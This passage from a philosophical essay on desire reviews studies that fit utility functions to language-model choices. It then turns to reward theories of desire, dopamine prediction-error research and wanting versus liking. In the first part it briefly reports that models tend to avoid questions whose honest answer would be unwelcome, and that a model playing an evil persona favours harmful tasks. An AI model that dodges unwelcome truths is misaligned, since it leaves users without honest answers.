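where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, a language model should choose x about 84% of the time. The strength of a preference therefore comes from how consistently the model chooses, whereas Nora's came from gambles.

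In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

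Studies from 2026 find similar coherence in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

A model can state a preference without acting on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on the task they chose. When models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A (a correlation of −0.67). Many models chose the shorter version of a tedious task more often than the shorter version of a creative one, and all 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. These choices are clearer cases of preference than a choice about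 a hypothetical kayak, because they determined what the model did next.

### When the order or the wording changes

*Utility Engineering* asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever was listed first. With $10,000 it chose the money in either order, and with $1,000 it chose the car. The researchers concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging the answers over both orders made the utilities fit better, which supports this reading. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little with the language of the prompt, typing errors or the labels on the options.

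Wang and colleagues count a model's preference for one answer position as incoherence when it produces cycles. After they excluded models with a strong position preference, the link between capability and coherence weakened somewhat for questions and was no longer statistically significant for occupational tasks. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from better models being less likely to choose an answer by its position. This would be an improvement, but a less interesting one than the growth of a value system.

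Other results suggest that the order of a model's preferences is more stable than their strength. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from a score for each token. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is equivalent to a standard economic model of an agent that adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Within a single prompt, the scores for "A" and "B" therefore count as utilities even if the model's answers make no sense. Researchers need to test whether these utilities stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter.

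Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings scored at or near the maximum for transitivity. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change the score it received, and adding a third option that was strictly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This is a serious problem for assigning coffee a utility of, say, 0.7, because that number depends on the strength of preferences as well as their order.

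In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that some models lack even a single preference order. If a model has one ranking with independent random noise, and it usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. They tested this rule on seven open-weight models. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Almost every combination of model and task violated the rule more than any single noisy ranking could explain, and violations remained when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

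This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4%, since one ranking can predict most choices even if the exceptions follow a pattern. But I doubt that the pattern always reflects competing values, because the same kind of violation appeared when models judged which of two cities had more people, a factual question that doesn't involve preferences.

Economists at the Federal Reserve also found that the description of a choice matters. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, studied games in which a model decides how to divide money between itself and someone else. Most models favoured equal splits. The researchers fitted a utility function that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the player's own money. For a player who has more than the other, it is

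U = own money − β × (own money − other's money)

Giving away a dollar costs the player a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so U rises if β is greater than 0.5. The fitted aversion to inequality was stronger than in similar experiments with people. In the November 2025 Kansas City Fed version of the paper, the model tended to keep more money when the social context was hidden. In a job-search task, where the model had to accept a wage or wait for a better one, some responses did not fit any consistent preferences.

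The reframing result does not prove that the models were inconsistent, because splitting money with a person may be a different outcome from dividing an anonymous sum. Similarly, Nora may want tea with a friend more than tea alone. But if every change in wording counts as a new outcome, a utility function will fit any set of choices.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases, asked separately for the probability of disease and for a decision, and worked out which utilities would explain the decisions. For example, if missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, and there is no option to defer, a rational agent diagnoses the disease whenever its probability is above 20%. The models' decisions matched the fitted utilities in 61% to 82% of cases. When the researchers added the model's own probability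 estimate to the prompt, the match rose to between 85% and 100%, but the fitted utilities changed substantially. In expected utility theory, restating what an agent already believes should not change what it wants. The models also described their own utilities poorly, since the utilities they stated matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions.

### Looking for the cause

All this evidence concerns how well a utility function summarises choices. *Utility Engineering* also found that a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, could predict the fitted utilities. But a probe can detect information that the network does not use to make its choices.

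Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further by changing the model's internal activity. They trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks, and its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's utilities for new tasks. The probe gave them a direction in the network's internal activity, which they added at the words describing one task and subtracted at the words describing the other. Varying the strength and sign of this change moved the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is close to changing the stored number for coffee, and it is the best evidence so far for realism about a language model's utilities.

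The same experiments make it harder to say whose utilities these are. When the model was instructed to play an evil character, its internal activity along this direction favoured harmful tasks over harmless ones. This activity helps cause the model's choices, but what it favours depends on the character the model is playing. Human preferences in the training text may also strongly influence what it favours. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* gave GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The paper reports that the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

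If utilities cause choices generally, they should affect more than answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know the promised outcome compared work done for an outcome the model ranked highly with work done for one it ranked low, and preferred the former 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because what they produced when simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives it.

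One explanation for the null result is that the models did not believe the sponsor would fund the cause. An agent with a strong preference has no reason to write a better essay if it thinks the essay will not affect the outcome. But Zhou and Ackerman also tried harmful causes, and the models wrote worse essays when winning would have funded one, even though they had no more reason to believe that this funding was real.

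## Is a desire a state of the system that learns from reward?

Action-based theorists and decision theorists both identify a desire by what it leads someone to do or choose. But wanting something also affects what a creature learns. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more readily next time if it wants biscuits. Learning-based theorists hold that this effect on learning is what makes a state a desire, and that effects on action are common but not essential.

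### Dretske on how learning recruits a belief

The idea goes back to Fred Dretske, who asked in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) how the meaning of an inner state could affect how a body moves. He distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a house cools and the thermostat turns on the heating, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever set up the thermostat so that a drop in temperature has this effect, such as an electrician who connected it to the boiler.

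Learning can give a state in an animal's brain control over its behavior. Suppose a thirsty rat gets water for pressing a bar, but only while a tone is sounding. Some state in the rat's brain occurs when the tone sounds, and so indicates the tone. At first this state has no influence on the rat's paws, but after enough rewarded presses it begins to move them. Reinforcement gives this state control, rather than some other one, because it indicates the tone, which is when pressing brings water. Dretske thought that the state thereby becomes a belief. Its physical properties make the paw move, while the fact that it indicates the tone explains why it came to control the paw.

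None of this would happen if the rat had just drunk its fill, because water would not then reinforce anything. For Dretske, a desire for water is what makes the rat receptive to water as a reinforcer. The desire determines which outcomes reinforce behaviour, and so which indicators learning will recruit. Dretske did not turn this into a complete theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, even list him among the philosophers who regard desire as essentially a source of motivation.

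### The reward theory

Timothy Schroeder supplied the complete theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder argued that only reward is essential:

*Reward:* an organism desires p if and only if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

A representation of P may be a perception or a thought that P is true. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) gives a shorter definition, on which to desire P intrinsically is to "constitute P as a reward". A reward, in their sense, is anything that triggers a certain kind of mostly unconscious learning. For example, a quiet pupil whose teacher smiles when he speaks may start to speak more in class without deciding to.

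Their example is Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. The partner steps forward, Juan steps back in time, and the partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes a little more likely to make the same step next time. The theory then implies that he wanted the smile, or something it signified. Perhaps he wants his partner's approval for its own sake and wants the smile because smiling is a way of approving, which would make his desire for the smile a realizer desire.

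Juan presumably wants approval even when he is asleep and his brain is producing no learning signal. Schroeder therefore identifies the desire with a lasting arrangement in Juan's brain that would make any representation of approval contribute to such a signal. Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) compares this arrangement to a light bulb with a switch, which is there whether or not the light is on. Arpaly and Schroeder explain aversions in the same way, using a punishment system that works alongside the reward system.

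Schroeder's case for this definition, which nobody would reach by reflecting on the word "desire", depends on treating desire as a natural kind. For Arpaly and Schroeder, a natural kind is one that scientists find useful in explaining, predicting and controlling what they study. The method starts from the familiar effects of desire, such as trying to get something, enjoying it and thinking about it, and looks for whatever in the brain causes them. If a single structure causes them, desire is a state of that structure, even if some of the familiar effects are sometimes missing. Similarly, gold vapour is still gold although it is neither solid nor yellow.

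The search can also fail. Pober traces the method to Paul Griffiths, who applied it to emotion in the 1990s and concluded that basic emotions such as anger have a different sort of cause from more intellectual ones. Griffiths thought that science should therefore drop the word "emotion", which would be like "jade", a single word for two different minerals.

Schroeder thought that the search succeeds for desire and leads to the reward system, a circuit in which neurons release dopamine. Carolyn Morillo had reached the same circuit by the same method in 1990, but she took its activity to be pleasure and so identified desires with episodes of pleasure. Schroeder replied that the activity constitutes learning and merely causes pleasure.

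The theory handles some cases that trouble action-based theorists. On this view, Radioman wants nothing unless the sound of a radio also drives his learning. Someone can want a committee to decide in her favour even if she has no disposition to influence it, because news of the decision could still drive her learning. The theory also allows the strength of a desire to stay constant while its effects vary. A father may be readier to help his daughter when he is wide awake than when he is sleepy, but it would be odd to conclude that he cares less about her then, as a utility function fitted to his choices might suggest.

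### What the monkeys' neurons did

Schroeder's argument depends on the claim that the dopamine circuit drives learning from reward. The best-known evidence for this comes from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. In *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993) trained two macaques to press levers for apple juice. Each monkey sat with one hand on a key, facing two levers. A green light above one lever marked it as the correct one, and a yellow light was the signal to reach for it. A drop of juice came half a second after a correct press. The researchers made the task harder in two stages. They first showed the green light a second before the yellow one. They then lengthened the gap and turned the green light off before the yellow one came on, so the monkey had to remember which lever to press.

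They recorded 239 dopamine neurons, 76 while the monkeys were learning one of the tasks and 163 once performance was steady. During learning, 25% of the neurons responded to the juice. Afterwards only 9% did, but 44% responded to the green light. They also examined nine neurons that fired when juice arrived. If the monkey touched the wrong lever and got no juice, all nine fired less than usual at the time when the juice would have come. Nothing had happened since the monkey touched the lever more than half a second earlier, so the timing of the dip must have depended on an expectation somewhere in the monkey's brain.

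Schultz and colleagues linked these brief responses to attention and motivation, and did not yet describe them as an error signal. None of the neurons kept firing in the gap between the two lights, so the researchers inferred that dopamine neurons do not themselves encode an expectation of reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gave the interpretation that became standard. It describes a simpler task in which an untrained monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light came on, and the juice no longer had any effect. If the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate.

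The prediction error in temporal-difference learning behaves in the same way. Suppose the juice gives a reward of 1, it comes one step after the light, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so its predicted reward just before the light stays at 0. Before learning, the predicted reward after the light is also 0. After learning, it is 1. The error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) then takes these values:

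| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| The juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The error at the light is 0.9 rather than 1 because the juice is still one step away. If a sound always came shortly before the light, the response should move back to the sound. These errors also explain blocking, a puzzling result from experiments on rats. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

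Later recordings supported this interpretation. *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) found that the neurons' responses changed along with the monkey's predictions during individual episodes of learning. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that, in a task with several steps, the responses closely matched the error that the theory gives for each step.

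A trained monkey still wants juice even though the juice no longer produces a learning signal. Schroeder's reward theory can explain this. The error is zero only because the predicted reward cancels out the actual reward, which is still 1. If the juice stopped coming, the monkey would learn from its absence. According to the theory, the desire is whatever gives juice its reward of 1, and that does not change as the monkey learns about the light. For the same reason, the strength of the desire should correspond to r rather than δ. Otherwise, people would want things less whenever they were sure of getting them.

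### Pober's revision

The formula contains another candidate for desire, which is the predicted reward V. Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong ones:

*Revised reward:* an organism desires P if and only if its reward system predicts that P will be rewarding.

Two of Pober's examples illustrate the difference. Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the idea. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer adored Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

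Marge's first bite presumably produced a positive learning signal, so the original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along. Homer's bar gave him no reward, so the theory also seems to imply that he did not want it even as he was unwrapping it. On the revised theory, Homer wanted the bar and Marge acquired her desire at the party, which is what most people would say.

Arpaly and Schroeder can redescribe these cases, so Pober does not regard them as a refutation. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and been wrong about where to find it. People sometimes say, after a disappointment, that the thing was not what they wanted. Still, these redescriptions leave out the desires that the examples seemed to be about, and they imply that people are surprisingly ignorant of what they want.

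The reward system's prediction may differ from what the person believes. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of this prediction, and his mouth might water even if he had read that the recipe had changed. Something can also raise a person's predicted reward without her wanting it. In the earlier coffee example, ground beans had a predicted reward of 9, but only because they led to coffee. Pober therefore identifies a desire for P with a standing readiness to respond to cues for P. The trained monkey responds to the light because of its association with juice, so the monkey wants juice, not light. The association is essential because a predicted reward is just a number, which does not determine what it is a prediction of.

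Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire for juice typically causes a monkey to try to get juice, so the desire must be active before the juice arrives. The reward comes only when the monkey receives or drinks the juice, which is too late to cause the attempt. Predicted reward, however, rises as soon as the light that signals juice comes on. Pober concludes that an occurrent desire for juice must be activity in the part of the system that predicts reward. Pober also compares a standing desire to an unlit bulb and an occurrent desire to the same bulb when lit, and infers that standing desires must belong to the predictive part too.

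The conclusion about occurrent desires is hard to reject. The inference to standing desires is weaker, because a standing desire could cause an action without being the state that becomes active just before it. Arpaly and Schroeder could use Dretske's distinction between structuring and triggering causes. The arrangement that makes juice rewarding explains why the monkey's brain came to predict reward from the light, so it is a structuring cause of the reaching, while the prediction is the triggering cause.

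This defence works for the monkey but has an odd result for Homer. The arrangement that made Milky Ways rewarding shaped his predictions in childhood and has since disappeared, so the defence implies that he buys the bar because of a desire he no longer has. Arpaly and Schroeder accept a similar verdict about addiction, holding that inflated predictions add motivation that is not part of the desire. Such a verdict is less plausible for a man who simply fancies a chocolate bar.

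### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with predicted reward but rejected the idea. They argued that a prediction of reward cannot be a desire, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. The reward itself avoids this problem. Whatever amount the system registers is the amount it receives, so it cannot be wrong about it.

Pober replies that the objection confuses two ideas about direction of fit that the philosopher Bence Nanay distinguishes, one about what a state represents and the other about how a creature uses it. A belief and a desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow have the same content, which clouds would make false. They differ only in what the person should do about the clouds. Schroeder himself holds that beliefs and desires get their content from the same capacities for representation. A desire could therefore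 have the content of a prediction, as long as the creature does not use it only as it uses a belief.

That answers the objection as Arpaly and Schroeder stated it, but not a closely related one. The reward system uses its predictions much as people use beliefs. When the Milky Way disappoints Homer, his predicted reward for Milky Ways falls to match the facts. The same state also moves him to go to the shop, so it has both directions of fit, like the "besires" that Smith tried to rule out.

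Pober can reply, as Holton did to Smith, that the two directions concern different contents. Homer's experience corrects his prediction of how rewarding a Milky Way would be, whereas his action changes whether he has one. Desires also do seem able to respond to experience in this way. After a few bad Milky Ways, most people would stop wanting them without having to reason about it.

### A learner that cannot move or feel

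Both reward theories imply that a creature could have desires without being able to act on them or feel anything about them. It could want sunny days without any tendency to enjoy them, to mind the clouds or to do anything about the weather, as long as representations of sunshine played the right part in its learning. Philosophers including Michael Bratman, Andrew Brook and Noa Latham have raised similar objections to learning-based theories.

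Schroeder answers that the usual effects of desire help us find the natural kind but do not define it, just as yellowness does not define gold. Whether this is enough depends on why we talk about desires. Chemists can tell us that a colourless vapour is gold because most people already accept that gold is whatever chemists find in the yellow samples. Someone who thinks the point of ascribing desires is to make sense of what creatures do has not accepted anything similar about desire.

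The example may also be less strange than it seems. Reward-based learning has to change something, and in a creature that cannot move, it could change what the creature attends to or thinks about. Haas (2023) notes in *The Evaluative Mind* that the "actions" of reinforcement learning include mental ones. If a motionless creature's thoughts kept returning to sunshine because representing sunshine had reinforced them, the creature would be a fairly good candidate for wanting sunshine. But an attention-based theorist would agree, so the example no longer supports the claim that learning alone is enough for desire. If we remove those thoughts as well, it is hard to see what the creature is learning to do.

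The opposite case, desire without reward-based learning, is at least as much of a problem. If a woman lost all capacity for reward-based learning after an injury but went on planning holidays, ringing her friends and looking forward to dinner, Schroeder's definition would imply that she wanted none of these things. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that such a person is impossible in practice because the reward system has so many functions in the human brain. That reply would not apply to artificial systems, which can stop learning when training ends and continue to act.

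### Is there one kind to find?

The natural kind method supports the reward theory only if a single structure underlies the familiar effects of desire. Lauria and Deonna list as a dogma the idea that the reward system is the key to desire. This idea could be wrong in at least two ways.

The word "desire" might cover two different kinds of state, as "jade" covers two different minerals. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that affective desires, which are closely related to pleasure, are quite distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers confuse the two. Craving a cigarette and having the goal of finishing a tax return by Friday seem very different, though both lead to action. If they have different causes in the brain, the reward theory might be right about the craving but not apply to the goal.

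Research on the origin of rewards suggests a similar division. Haas describes two proposals, which could both be true. Evolution may have given animals mechanisms that turn certain sensations, such as the taste of food, into rewards. People may also set themselves goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and their brains may generate reward as they get closer. If the second proposal is correct, a person's goal explains why progress toward it is rewarding. A reward theorist can say that having the goal constitutes marriage as a reward. But then the goal may be a state outside the reward system, and that state is a good candidate for the desire.

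A more radical possibility is that neuroscience doesn't need the concept of desire. Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, points out that philosophers who use brain research to decide between theories of motivation usually assume that beliefs and desires will survive in some form. Neuroscientists who study choice instead explain it using subjective value, a quantity they took from economics and look for in the firing of neurons. Hartner doubts that anyone can accurately translate these explanations into talk of beliefs and desires. He concludes only that scientists may have to develop their own concepts, not that there are no desires. This would still be a problem for Schroeder's method, because it works by finding the thing in the brain that "desire" already refers to.

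### Does dopamine carry the error?

The match between dopamine and prediction error is also less secure than when Schroeder wrote. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn backwards. After getting juice, an animal works out which events tend to come before it, instead of starting from the light and correcting a forecast. According to this proposal, dopamine release reflects what the animal has learned about causes and only sometimes resembles a prediction error.

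Lechen Qian and colleagues later tested the two accounts on mice that had learned to expect a reward after a cue. The mice's dopamine response to the cue fell when the researchers added extra rewards without warning, but not when a different cue announced the extra rewards. Temporal-difference learning, the older account, could explain this if the model suitably represented the intervals between trials, but the backward-looking model could not. The result favours temporal-difference learning, but also shows how much that account depends on assumptions about how an animal represents its situation.

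Other recordings suggest that dopamine has more than one function. The bursts in the monkey experiments last a fraction of a second, but dopamine neurons also fire at a slower background rate. *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values* reports that this slower activity follows the value of a reward as it changes from moment to moment. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* links dopamine in monkeys to their performance over long stretches of a task.

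How much the dispute over dopamine matters to a reward theory depends on whether the theory is about a function or a particular brain circuit. Pober describes the reward system by its function and declines to say which neurons carry it out until the dispute is settled. Animals can anticipate rewards only if some part of the brain predicts them, so his theory would still hold if dopamine turned out to do something else. The dispute is a bigger threat to Schroeder's theory because he argued that the dopamine circuit is the common cause of the effects of desire. Even he could accept a backward-looking form of learning, as long as representations of juice trigger it.

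### Who divides up the situations?

Qian's result raises the question of what divides the world into states in every model of this kind. Predicted rewards attach to states, such as "the light is on" or "the beans are ground", so the division has to exist before learning can begin. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way a person divides the world into states is part of what that person values. She opposes the view that values consist only of quantities such as reward, and names Schroeder's theory as one of the more sophisticated versions of it.

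Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. As far as she can tell, Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. Someone who asked instead whether to have something spicy might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that some of her old values survive in the way she sets out her options.

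A reward theorist might answer that how an agent divides up its world merely reflects its rewards. Aronowitz agrees that this can be true of an artificial agent. Suppose engineers build one agent to find its way out of hedge mazes and another to trim the hedges. The first needs only a floor plan, while the second has to represent the height of each hedge. The engineers can work out the best way for each agent to divide up its world from the reward, the mazes and how much computation each representation requires.

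In people, the divisions have other sources. In one experiment that Aronowitz discusses, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Nobody could have predicted this difference from what the viewers found rewarding.

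The experiment shows that rewards do not determine how people divide up events, but not that the divisions are values. French speakers presumably do not care more than German speakers about people turning corners. Masha is a better example because her categories come from something she used to care about, but even her question about lunch could be a habit, like taking the road to her old house. A reward theorist could propose testing whether eating meat with dairy still produces a slight negative learning signal in Masha. If it did, she would have an aversion to it by Schroeder's definition, and there would be no need to look for values elsewhere.

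Aronowitz also describes Hamza, who always picks whichever option on his list is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating would matter more to birds. If he regularly overlooks such distinctions, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. It seems at least as natural to say that he cares about birds but plans badly, though if he never thought about which distinctions matter to birds, his friends would eventually wonder whether he cares.

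A more modest version of her point is a problem for both reward theories. Rewards attach to representations, so what someone wants depends on how their brain classifies what happens. Juan's learning signal might attach to his partner's smile, to approval in general or to a dance that goes smoothly, and Marge's to frog legs or to anything that tastes like chicken. The signal could be equally large in each case, so measuring it would not show which of these they want. To find out, someone would have to separate the possibilities. For instance, Juan's partner could smile while telling him he dances badly, to see whether he still learns the step.

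## What does the difference between wanting and liking show?

People mostly want what they enjoy, but wanting and enjoying may depend on different processes in the brain. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine produces the desire for a reward but not the pleasure of getting it. The dominant view in the 1980s was that a single process lay behind both, and that dopamine carried it out by producing pleasure.

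They call the pull "wanting" and the pleasure reaction "liking". They use quotation marks because both can occur unconsciously, whereas the ordinary words suggest a feeling. Their technical name for "wanting" is incentive salience. An animal's brain might hold only the information that a lever is a piece of metal that appears just before food. Once the lever has incentive salience, it also grabs the animal's attention and attracts the animal.

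Researchers measure "wanting" by what an animal does to get something, such as how much it eats, what it chooses and how hard it works. A cue for a reward can also have incentive salience. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs of incentive salience: the animal approaches the cue, works to make the cue appear, and tries harder to get the reward when the cue is present. Pavlov missed the first sign because he restrained his dogs. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) suggests that some of them would have approached the bell if they had been free to move.

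None of this measures "liking" unless we assume that animals want things exactly as much as they like them. Berridge and Robinson therefore used facial reactions to taste. Newborn babies and rats both react differently to sweet and bitter tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after sugar, but gape and shake their heads after bitter quinine. A researcher can squirt the liquid into a rat's mouth through a tube and count the reactions in slow-motion video, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste.

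### Taking dopamine away

Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside a full bowl of food, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. If dopamine produces pleasure, the obvious explanation is that they no longer enjoy eating.

To test this, Berridge and Robinson gave 28 rats a toxin that kills dopamine neurons and gave ten others an injection without the toxin. They used a stomach tube to feed the rats that stopped eating, and reported results only for the twelve that refused all food throughout the experiment. These rats had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in one brain area, the neostriatum, and 74% in another, the nucleus accumbens, and three had lost over 99% in both. Yet the twelve rats showed about as many pleasure reactions to sugar as the healthy rats did, and both groups reacted more to a stronger solution.

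There is good evidence that the reactions of rats without dopamine still reflected an evaluation of the taste and were not mere reflexes. The researchers gave the rats a new, pleasant taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride. The rats without dopamine learned to react to the taste with disgust, much as healthy rats did. The brainstem can produce such reactions alone, but a rat needs its forebrain to learn to dislike a taste. The result also suggests that rats can learn some things about rewards without dopamine, which is a problem for Schroeder's claim that the dopamine circuit is what makes something a reward.

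The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a slight loss of pleasure, but not the large loss that the older view predicted. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, likewise rate sugar and milkshakes as normally pleasant, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

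### Adding more

Increasing dopamine has the opposite effect on pursuit. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine, which left them with 70% more dopamine between their neurons. They pursued a sweet reward along a runway more eagerly than normal mice did, but they did not show more pleasure reactions to the taste of sugar.

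In an earlier experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat eagerly by electrically stimulating part of the hypothalamus. The stimulation did not increase the rats' pleasure reactions and, if anything, increased their disgust. The rats are a more striking case of pursuit without pleasure than the mice, but the mice are better evidence about dopamine itself, because the stimulation affects many other brain systems too.

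The extra pursuit may instead occur because dopamine makes animals less sensitive to effort, without making the food any more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget* discusses experiments in which changing dopamine altered how much work animals would do for the better of two foods, but not which food they preferred when both were freely available. A mouse could therefore run faster towards sugar because effort deters it less or because the sugar attracts it more.

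Another doubt is whether "wanting" and "liking" often separate in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats such cases as departures from the norm, many of which involve artificial interference with dopamine. That seems a fair point about how common they are, but it matters little to the philosophical question of whether wanting and liking are the same thing, since they are distinct if they can be separated at all, even by a surgeon's electrode.

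### A cue for disgusting salt

The experiments so far compare "wanting" with present pleasure. An experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, compared it with everything an animal had learned from past rewards. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson of the earlier work, who is Terry.)

Twelve rats were trained with three levers that slid out of the walls. One lever came with a squirt of salt solution into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. The second came with a squirt of sugar solution, and the third with nothing. The rats could not influence the squirts. After at least 50 pairings with each taste, they nibbled the sugar lever and ignored the third. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

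The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared without any squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although pressing had never done anything. They treated the other two levers as before. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

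This is a problem for a learner that relies on stored predictions. Suppose each squirt of salt gives a reward of −10. After enough pairings, V, the predicted reward when the lever appears, is close to −10. Only a prediction error can change V, and on the first trial of the test, the rat had not yet experienced what followed the lever in its new condition, so V was still about −10. A rat guided by V alone would have backed away, and would have started to approach only after tasting salt and finding it good.

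Counting sodium deficiency as part of the rat's situation does not help much. The rat would then be in a new situation with no stored prediction, which might explain indifference to the lever but not eager nibbling.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) adds a term for the state of the body. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to the salt lever, the cue's pull is

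Ṽ = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the value learned in training, κ (kappa) reflects the current state of the brain and body, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. When the rat is in the same state as in training, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −4 and sodium deficiency raises log κ to 6, r + log κ becomes +2 and the cue turns attractive without any new learning.

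Dayan and Berridge (2014) acknowledge in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that this formula describes the change but does not explain how the brain produces it. The salt lever became attractive while the sugar lever stayed as it was, so the rat must have stored which taste each lever predicted, as well as how good or bad that taste had been. Dayan and Berridge call this model-based learning because the rat uses a model of which events follow which. The lever brings saltiness to mind, and the rat's brain then evaluates saltiness according to what its body needs.

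A model-based learner would pass the test only if it could work out the value of a taste in a bodily state it had never experienced. If it looked up the value of saltiness in its memory, it would find only disgust. The model might be very simple, since rats without a neocortex can also revalue salt cues when they become sodium-deficient. Dayan and Berridge's simplest suggestion is Pavlov's idea that a cue activates some of the brain's sensory response to the thing it predicts, but they did not offer a complete algorithm.

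Later work supplies part of an explanation. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons fired less than usual. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced bursts larger than those previously seen for sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models this with a reinforcement learner that tracks how far the body is from its healthy balance, so the same taste can give a positive or negative reward depending on the body's state. But this reward comes with the taste, and the rats in the lever experiment approached the lever before tasting anything. To explain that, the learner would still have to predict the taste from the lever.

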